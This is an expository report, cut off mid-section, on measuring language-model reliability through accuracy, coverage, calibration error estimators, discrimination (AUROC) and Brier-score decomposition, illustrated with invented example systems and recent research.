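# Accuracy, Calibration and Completeness as Separate Grounds for Trusting Language Models

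## The basic terms, shown on three example systems

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. It answers questions and follows written instructions by producing text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to be just as fluent. Researchers therefore measure several properties that might justify relying on a model. Accuracy is how often the model is right. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. Completeness is how much of what the user needed appears in the output. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

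Someone who asks a model about a drug dose or a filing deadline gets a single answer and has to act on it, check it or drop it. An average score over thousands of test questions helps only a little with that decision. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) illustrate this in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* with two models that are both right 90% of the time. One model's confidence drops when it is wrong, which gives its user some idea of which answers to check, while the other's wrong answers look just like its right ones.

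Most users don't visibly check what an AI assistant tells them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from an assistant. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Some of the other users may have looked the matter up elsewhere, which a transcript wouldn't show. The assistants gave users little help with checking. Although 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Biswas and Lin distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A user who doesn't trust an answer much can still rely on it because checking takes too long.

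### What can happen to a question

The easiest case to measure is a short factual question with one agreed answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 such questions and sorts each reply into one of four outcomes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. "28.0" is wrong. The fourth outcome is a reply that gives no answer, such as "I'm not certain of the exact value".

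That fourth outcome is an abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes three grounds for abstaining: the question may have no clear answer, the model's confidence in its answer may be too low, or answering may conflict with human values, for instance by endangering someone. The second ground matters most for comparing accuracy, calibration and completeness. The survey also describes partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer but then offers a guess.

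Graders use different rules for such half-answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Under its grading rules, a reply is wrong if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even if that part is hedged. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, but a reply that names him and adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as wrong. Under the grading instructions of a later version, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a hedged reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. A hedged reply that settles on one name is marked right or wrong according to that name. How often a model appears to abstain therefore depends partly on the grading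 rules.

Three rates follow from these outcomes:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions. Abstentions and partly correct answers stay in the denominator, so they count as not correct.
- Coverage is the number of questions the model answered divided by the number of all questions.
- Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model answered. One minus precision is the selective risk, the error rate among the answers given.

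Accuracy is coverage multiplied by precision. A model that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right has 80% coverage, 75% precision and 60% accuracy. It could raise its accuracy by getting more of its 80 answers right, or by guessing at the other 20 and getting some right. We can't tell from accuracy alone which of these happened.

The names vary between publications. Wei and colleagues call precision "correct given attempted". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, calls it "attempted accuracy" and calls the share of questions without an attempt the "hedging rate". Wen and colleagues call precision "reliable accuracy". Their survey also includes "abstention accuracy", which credits a model for abstaining on questions it should not answer. Accuracy as used here never gives credit for an abstention.

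None of these rates measures whether an answer is complete. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that was asked how a microphone's performance had been characterized before deployment. The system correctly named the four measurements involved but left out the calibration parameters that went with the sensitivity measurement. Specialists in the field considered the description inaccurate without those parameters. The schema has separate codes for "incomplete" and "incorrect", and an answer can receive both.

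In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of gap. They break a collection of background texts into single facts, keep those relevant to the user's question and compute the share that the answer includes. If the texts contain ten relevant facts and an answer gives six of them and nothing false, its precision is 100% and its comprehensiveness is 60%. They argue that omissions can do as much harm as false statements in sensitive fields.

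In this report, an omission counts against completeness only if the system could have supplied the missing material. If the system had no means of producing a fact, its absence is a gap in knowledge instead. A short question calls for only one answer, so coverage is the nearest simple measure of completeness. It is a rough measure because some of the answers a model withholds would have been wrong, and the user didn't need those.

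### Where a confidence figure comes from

Confidence is a number attached to an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. It has three usual sources.

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer, or for a phrase from a fixed list. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the list has ten phrases, each tied to a range, such as 60% to 70% for "Likely" and 90% to 100% for "Almost certain". In ordinary conversation, nobody defines hedges this way. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked up to ten native speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed to them. The English speakers' ranges were on average about 23 percentage points wide. Japanese speakers read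 strong expressions of certainty as weaker than speakers of the other languages did. A hedge is therefore an imprecise signal of confidence even if it is truthful.

Token probabilities are a second source. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to one. Suppose A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.40, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, with the remaining half spread over other tokens. The model's confidence in A is then 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 80%. For a free-text answer, researchers can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.36. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which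 here is 0.6. Terranova and colleagues note that the services that sell access to leading models often don't release these probabilities.

The third source is agreement among repeated samples. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If seven runs out of ten give the same answer, the confidence in it is 70%. Terranova and colleagues sampled ten times per question, and Wei and colleagues a hundred. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but every extra run costs money, especially with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It also misses mistakes that a model makes on every run, because agreement is then perfect. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and compared each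 answer with three further samples. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

These sources can give different levels of confidence in the same answer, and findings differ on which is best. Terranova and colleagues compared them on multiple-choice questions across 23 versions of openly available models. Token probabilities came closest to the actual share of right answers, followed by agreement, hedges in words, and stated percentages. When they removed the answer options and let some of the models reply freely, hedges did better than token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence was much better than agreement at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They used a different measure, models and questions, so the two findings don't contradict each other outright.

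The way confidence is measured can matter as much as its source. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. That probability averaged about 15% after the bare question and about 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set they tried, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated.

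It is also somewhat unclear what stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across all eight combinations of four models and two question sets, confidence stated on a ten-step scale predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other. On this evidence, a stated 95% partly reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer, not only how likely the answer is to be correct.

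Still, stated confidence and agreement each seem to pick up something that the other misses. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, averaged the two. With two samples per question, the average separated right from wrong answers better than either signal alone did with eight. A confidence figure therefore means little without a note of how it was obtained. The example that follows uses only stated confidence, the kind that an ordinary user can see.

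### Systems A, B and C

The three example systems have the same knowledge. If they had to answer the same 100 questions, they would all give the same answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. They differ only in what they show the user.

System A answers all 100 questions and states 95% confidence on each. System B answers 40 of them, gets 38 right and states 95% confidence on each. It abstains on the other 60, of which it would have got 32 right. System C answers all 100, stating 95% confidence on the 40 that B answers and 53% on the other 60. The systems are invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and later sections use them again.

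| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 38 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 95% on all 100 | 95% on 40 | 95% on 40, 53% on 60 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 38% | 70% |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Precision | 70% | 95% | 70% |

System A gets 70 of 100 answers right, but its user can't tell which ones. A states 95% confidence in every answer, which suggests about five errors when there are 30. Someone who had seen A's record could use 70% instead, which would better match A's accuracy but would still be the same for every answer. The user would have to check all 100 answers to find the 30 errors.

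An answer from B deserves much more trust, since only two in 40 are wrong. Its abstentions are harder to interpret. B abstains when it isn't sure enough to answer, but 32 of the 60 missing answers would have been right. A real user sees only 60 replies of "I don't know" and can't tell how many correct answers B withheld.

C's user gets everything that A supplies, plus a usable warning about which answers are less reliable. C marks 40 answers 95%, and 38 of them (95%) are right. It marks the other 60 answers 53%, and 32 of them (53%) are right. Somebody preparing for a pub quiz might accept all 100 answers, while somebody working out a drug dose might act on the first group and look up every answer in the second. Discarding the 53% answers leaves exactly what B provides, so C's user can be as cautious as B's user when the stakes are high, but B's user has no way to recover the 32 right answers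 in the discarded group.

Systems A and C in the table differ only in their confidence figures. They have the same accuracy, coverage and precision, so a leaderboard built on those three rates would rank them equal. The same problem arises with real systems, though their confidence is spread over many values and their questions don't split cleanly into two groups.

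## What calibration is and how its error is measured

System C's 95% answers are right 95% of the time, and its 53% answers are right 53% of the time. A model with this property is calibrated. In symbols, calibration requires that

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

for every confidence p that the model uses. The vertical bar means "given that", so among answers with confidence p, a share p must be correct. A model is overconfident where fewer answers are right than its confidence implies, and underconfident where more are.

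The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Machine-learning researchers still cite the version in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they put the chance of rain at about 30%, and if the other probabilities they quote match in the same way. This kind of check was already established when Dawid wrote. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces tables comparing forecast probabilities with observed frequencies back to 1920, and Dawid cites work from 1977 in which experienced forecasters were mostly well calibrated.

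A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because an answer given with 80% confidence can turn out right or wrong without 80% being the wrong figure. Measured calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question and gets 90% of geography questions right but only 50% of tax questions. It is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of both, but overconfident for someone who asks only about tax. Dawid describes a similar case, in which a forecaster always quotes the frequency of an event so far. If the event tends to occur in runs, the forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about the occasions that follow an occurrence.

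Dawid's main result was a proof that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. He considered this a problem for the theory, since few real forecasters are well calibrated and no realistic one would be so sure. Obeying the laws of probability is therefore no evidence of calibration, which has to be established by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

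### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots that comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. (The text of Wang's 2023 survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, reverses these.) System A has a single point, at 95% confidence and 70% correct, well below the diagonal. System C has two points, both practically on it.

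Real models use more confidence values than that, often with only a few answers at each, so researchers group similar values into bins. Expected calibration error, or ECE, then reduces the diagram to one number:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example ten bins that each span ten percentage points.
2. Work out the mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin.
3. Take the gap between the two, ignoring its sign.
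4. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of all answers, and add up the results.

Written as a formula, with n_b answers in bin b and N answers in total:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − mean confidence in b|

For the three example systems, the calculation looks like this:

| System | Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
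| A | 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 50–60% | 60 | 53% | 53.3% | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.002 |

System A has an ECE of 0.25, so its confidence is off by 25 percentage points on average. System C has an ECE of 0.002, which comes only from rounding 32 out of 60 down to 53%.

System B also has an ECE of 0, although it withheld 32 correct answers. ECE covers only the answers a system gives, so it leaves out B's 60 abstentions, which have no stated confidence. B could abstain on 90 questions and still score 0, as long as the accuracy of its remaining answers matched their stated confidence.

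One way to deal with this is to assign a confidence to refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and treats a refusal as a random choice with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most on difficult questions look better. This affects the paper's main measure, the Brier score, but would have little effect on ECE. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated at 25% confidence, and B's ECE would stay close to 0. ECE therefore needs to be reported together with coverage.

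The same applies when researchers compare sources of confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) had data on stated confidence for 1,166 answers and on two other signals for about 2,400 each. Comparing the ECEs on these different sets would have mixed differences in calibration with differences in the questions, so the study also compared the signals on the 842 questions for which it had all three.

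### What goes wrong inside the bins

Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 40% are right, and 50 answers at 70% confidence, of which 90% are right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and underconfident by 20 points in the second. If one bin holds all 100 answers, mean confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the same answers give an ECE of 0.20.

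Narrower bins reduce this problem, but they hold fewer answers, so chance produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model has ten answers in a bin at 50%, exactly five will be right only about a quarter of the time. Any other result leaves a gap of at least 0.10. ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so bins with too many right answers don't cancel out bins with too few, and the expected gap is about 0.12 even though the model has no calibration error. With 100 answers in the bin it falls to 0.04, and with 1,000 to about 0.013.

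Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022). They built artificial models with known calibration error and confidence values distributed like those of real image classifiers. In one simulation, they drew 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, sorted them into 15 bins, and repeated this a million times. The measured ECE was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated models.

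In their simulations, detecting a miscalibration of two percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. Tests with fewer than 500 answers could reliably detect only miscalibration above ten points. SimpleQA, with 4,326 questions, falls between these sizes. ConfidenceBench has only 200 questions, so small differences in ECE on it mean very little.

ECE tends to be too low with wide bins and too high with narrow ones, so the number of bins can change how two signals compare. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. On the 842 shared questions, the two look equally well calibrated with ten bins, with ECEs of 0.033 for stated confidence and 0.034 for the probe. With 15 bins the probe looks clearly worse, at 0.050 against 0.037.

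Calibration error is harder to measure in language models because they state confidence in round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Most bins are therefore nearly empty, and the gaps between confidence and accuracy in those bins are erratic because they are based on so few answers.

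ECE can also jump after a tiny change in confidence. Suppose a model states 50% confidence on every answer and half are right, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence then rises to 50.1% on the right answers and falls to 49.9% on the wrong ones, and a bin boundary at 50% separates the two groups, each group has a gap of 0.499 between confidence and accuracy. The model's ECE is then 0.499, even though no user would notice a difference of 0.2 points in confidence.

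### Repairs to ECE

The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers instead of spanning the same width. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses them because a good model's confidence on a question with four options rarely falls below 25%, which leaves the lowest equal-width bins empty or unreliable. It also sets the number of bins with a formula based on sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width ones.

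Equal-mass bins work less well when a model often gives the same round number as its confidence. One of the models that Dai and Wang tested stated exactly 100 on 68% of its answers. With ten equal-mass bins, those answers would fill about seven. Since they all have the same confidence, the way they are divided among the bins is arbitrary, and the extra bins add noise but no detail. For a model like that, it seems more sensible to compute the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each number it uses often.

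Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins, called ECE-sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until the share of correct answers no longer rises from each bin to the next, then goes back to the last number at which it did. They reasoned that answers with higher confidence should be right at least as often, so a dip probably comes from having too few answers in a bin. They also tested which of three methods for correcting a model's confidence each estimator would select for ten image classifiers. The choice based on ECE-sweep matched their best estimate of the right one for seven classifiers, and the choice based on ordinary ECE matched it for three. Several years later, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applied ECE-sweep to all of its language-model results.

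ECE-sweep still has bins and therefore boundaries. Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced smooth ECE, which has no bins and so removes the jumps that boundaries cause. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over all answers, giving nearby answers the most weight. The method sets the width of this neighborhood equal to the resulting calibration error, so the researcher does not choose it. In the example with 50.1% and 49.9%, smooth ECE is only about 0.02. The name is ambiguous, however. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another measure also called smooth ECE and a third called smooth calibration error, each with a different definition.

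Two estimators from 2026 deal with the small-sample bias in other ways. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the answers into parts and trains a separate program on most of them to predict, from the confidence alone, how often answers are right. The program then indicates whether the confidence of each answer in the held-back part is too high or too low. If it indicates "too high", the answer contributes its confidence minus its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and if "too low", the outcome minus the confidence. The estimate is the average contribution.

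For system A, the program would soon learn that 95% is too high, and the average would be 0.95 minus 0.70, or 0.25. For a perfectly calibrated model, the program can only guess the direction, and right and wrong guesses average out to zero, whereas ordinary ECE would show a gap. A wrong direction can only lower the expected estimate, so V-ECE doesn't overestimate the true error on average.

Berta and colleagues compared V-ECE with 16 other estimators on artificial outcomes modeled on 176 real classifiers. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the ordinary absolute gap in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. In overall accuracy, though, the standard version of V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE over 15 equal-mass bins. Estimators that reused their data were also better at ranking models by calibration. The main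 advantage of V-ECE for right-or-wrong answers is knowing that its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. These results may not fully apply to language models, because the classifiers were trained on tabular data and many were already well calibrated.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) introduces the other new estimator, rankECE. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by that of the next answer, and averages the products. Neighboring answers have almost the same confidence, so they share any miscalibration, but the random variation in their outcomes is independent. That variation averages out of the products, leaving the square of the shared miscalibration. For system A the result would be about 0.06, which is 0.25 squared, so it is not directly comparable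 with an ordinary ECE. The basic version also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence. Stated confidences routinely tie, but the paper provides an extension for this case.

In tests on four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, rankECE came much closer than binned estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and poorly for the other two, and a researcher wouldn't know in advance which result to expect.

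No estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every possible model. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, without some assumption about the model, the worst-case error of any estimate stays above a fixed amount however much data there is. This is because the true share of correct answers could vary between neighboring confidence values too quickly for any sample to reveal. Such models are probably rare, and the problem may be smaller in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) found that for trained image classifiers, binned ECE stayed close to a smoothed version without its jumps. For language models that use about 20 different confidence values, the number of test questions probably matters more than the choice among the better estimators.

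### Overconfidence and underconfidence

By themselves, all these measures give the size of the error but not its direction. The simplest signed measure is mean confidence minus accuracy among the answers given, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibration gap. A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. System A's gap is +0.25, and system C's is practically zero.

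A miscalibrated model can have a calibration gap of zero, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel across the whole test. In the earlier example, the 60% answers were overconfident by 20 points and the 70% answers were underconfident by 20, so the gap was 0. Berta and colleagues avoid this by estimating overconfidence and underconfidence separately. In the example, each would be 0.10, adding up to the full error of 0.20.

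Splitting results by type of question can also reveal differences that a single average would hide. ConfidenceBench includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and exact wording but slightly underconfident on these unknowable ones.

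Overconfidence leads users to act on answers they should have checked, while underconfidence leads them to check answers they could have used. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable in most uses, which seems right for drug doses but less obvious for trivia questions. Where one badly wrong group of answers could do serious harm, an average such as ECE may be the wrong summary. Wang's survey describes maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. If 95 answers are perfectly calibrated and the other five share a bin that is off by 60 points, ECE is 0.03 and the maximum error is 0.60. The maximum is also the measure most easily distorted by a bin with few answers.

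### Free text

Every measure so far needs a confidence for each answer and a verdict of right or wrong. Both are easy to get from multiple-choice tests but harder to get from free text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets*, give three reasons why confidence is hard to obtain for free text. The same answer can be worded in many ways. Training on human feedback and the way a model picks its tokens often skew the token probabilities. The number of possible texts also grows so fast with length that nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct ones.

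A model can seem underconfident if its probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. A model asked who wrote *Frankenstein* might assign a probability of 50% to "Mary Shelley", 25% to "It was Mary Shelley" and 15% to "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". These all name the same author, so the model's confidence in that author is 90%, but a researcher who looked only at the most likely wording would record 50%. If the model is right on 90% of such questions, it will look 40 points underconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated.

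Researchers group answers by meaning before they add up probabilities or count repeated samples. This works when there is one right answer. But if a model is asked to name a river in France, ten samples might include the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône, and agreement would be low even though every answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish this kind of uncertainty, which comes from the question, from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Standard calibration measures treat the two alike. For requests with many valid responses, Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the spread of a model's outputs with a reference spread, though someone has to choose the reference.

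Measuring calibration also requires a grader to mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, of which 70 are right, 10 are partly right and 20 are wrong. The model is overconfident by ten percentage points if the grader counts the partly right answers as wrong, and perfectly calibrated if the grader counts them as right. Grading mistakes can also change the result. A grader who rejects correct answers because of unusual wording makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

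A longer answer can't be graded as simply right or wrong. A biography, for example, may contain 30 claims, most of them true. Researchers can instead split it into claims and give each one a confidence and a grade. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that measured calibration on free-form questions with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Both length-adjusted token probabilities and agreement among samples gave better-calibrated confidence than an older type of model trained for the task. But two studies of free text can report different calibration errors for the same model because they group, split or grade answers differently.

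### The case for reporting calibration as standard

In September 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that calibration results are missing mainly because developers are not in the habit of reporting them, and no longer for technical reasons. Most widely used tests have short answers, multiple-choice options, checkable mathematics or code that either runs correctly or doesn't, so answers can already be marked right or wrong. Researchers can also ask a model for its confidence on almost any task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included it, but later releases did not continue the practice. The review was meant as an illustration, and they say they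 may have missed isolated cases.

They add a reason that concerns research itself. Researchers now use language models to grade other models' outputs, write training data and choose which examples people should label. These methods often rely on the model's confidence, but hardly anyone checks whether that confidence is reliable. A grader that is confidently wrong distorts the rankings it produces, and confident errors in generated training data carry over to the model trained on it. When several models work in sequence, later models build on the overconfident mistakes of earlier ones.

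They propose that each field keep its usual measure of performance and report a calibration score next to it, and that the major leaderboards add a column for one. Peer reviewers would treat a missing score as a flaw in method, like leaving out basic training settings. Researchers would state which source of confidence they tested and agree on standard wording for asking models how confident they are. Work on free text would continue at the same time, so that its difficulties don't delay reporting where the measures already work. Hu and colleagues, writing two months later, also want calibration scores in standard test results, but they regard ECE as increasingly inadequate for models that write long texts and take actions.

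The argument for reporting ECE is strong, since doing so takes little effort and users currently get no comparable figures. But ECE values alone could mislead. A system could improve its score by abstaining more, as B shows. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model could even reach an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer. On a test with a few hundred questions, much of the difference between two models would be noise. To choose between models, users would also need the coverage, the number of answers, the source of the confidence and the method of estimation.

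## Why calibrated confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones

A fourth example system, D, gives the same 100 answers as systems A and C, 70 right and 30 wrong, and states 70% confidence in each one. D is therefore perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its user learns the overall error rate, which A's user doesn't, but can't use the confidence to decide which answers to check, because it is the same for all of them.

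D's confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it lacks discrimination. A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other.

### Measuring discrimination with AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

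System C has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 possible pairs:

- In 1,064 pairs (38 × 28), the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one 53%. These count in full.
- In 972 pairs (38 × 2 plus 32 × 28), both answers have the same confidence. These count half, which adds 486.
- In 64 pairs (32 × 2), the wrong answer has the higher confidence. These count as zero.

C's AUROC is therefore 1,550 divided by 2,100, or 0.74. This is realistic, since most of the averages Del and colleagues found for reasoning models were between 0.70 and 0.85. Systems A and D both have an AUROC of 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

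System B also has an AUROC of 0.5, which seems too low for a system whose answers are 95% right. B withholds its doubtful answers instead of giving them with low confidence, and AUROC, like ECE, covers only the answers a system gives.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would not change it. Del and colleagues chose it partly for this reason. Models often state confidence on a distorted scale, and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values, so neither is easy to interpret as a probability.

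However, confidence can rank answers perfectly and still be badly wrong as a number. A system might state 99% on all 70 of its right answers and 90% on all 30 of its wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 1, but its stated confidence would imply about four errors in 100 answers, when there are 30. Grouping the answers by stated confidence gives an ECE of 0.28, slightly worse than A's. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this as being discriminative yet miscalibrated. A user who had seen the system's record could reject every 90% answer and be left with no errors, but a new user would probably accept them all.

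### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one.

The score splits into three parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973:

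Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

We compute them by grouping the answers by confidence. Group k contains n_k answers with confidence c_k, and a_k is the share of them that are right. Across all groups, N is the number of answers and a is the share that are right.

- Miscalibration = Σ (n_k / N) × (c_k − a_k)². This is like ECE, but with squared gaps.
- Resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − a)². It is large when some groups are right much more often than others.
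- Uncertainty = a × (1 − a). It depends only on how many answers are right, whatever confidence the system states.

System C is right 95% of the time in one group and 53.3% in the other, compared with 70% overall. Its resolution is 0.4 × 0.25² plus 0.6 × 0.167², or 0.0417. Systems A and D have only one group each, so their resolution is zero.

| System | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
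|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.0000 | 0.0417 | 0.21 | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.74 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |

ECE hardly distinguishes C from D, and AUROC doesn't distinguish A from D. The Brier score puts A, C and D in a sensible order, but it can mislead when systems answer different questions. B's Brier score over its 40 answers is 0.0475, far below C's, but B's resolution is zero. The low score comes entirely from the uncertainty term, which is small because 95% of those answers are right.

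The imaginary system with confidences of 99% and 90% has a Brier score of 0.243, which is worse than D's. Its resolution is 0.21, the highest possible for 70 right answers in 100, so its whole score comes from miscalibration. Someone who compared only Brier scores would choose D and miss a system whose confidence they could use to identify every error.

Similarly, one weather forecast can have more resolution than another and still score worse because it is less well calibrated. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) splits the Brier scores, where lower is better, of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. The forecast from the European weather centre's leading system had more resolution than a simple reference forecast based on past weather, 0.044 against 0.032. But its miscalibration was three times as large, so its total score was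 0.266 against the reference forecast's 0.234. Stating the overall frequency of rain every day would also have beaten the European forecast, with a score of 0.244.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a contrast much like the one between D and C. These are its results for five small Qwen2.5 models on the 842 shared questions:

| Signal | ECE (ten bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
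|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and agreement the worst. The Brier score reverses that order, because agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. The models got only 28% of these questions right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never rose above 50% after recalibration. It stayed near the average, much as D's does. The study concludes that stated confidence shouldn't be used alone to decide which answers go to a human, although agreement takes about ten times as much computation. It tested only small models from one family, so the difference may be larger or smaller in leading systems.

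### Why ECE can be gamed

A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating something other than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other number gives a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer has a true probability q of being right and a model states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

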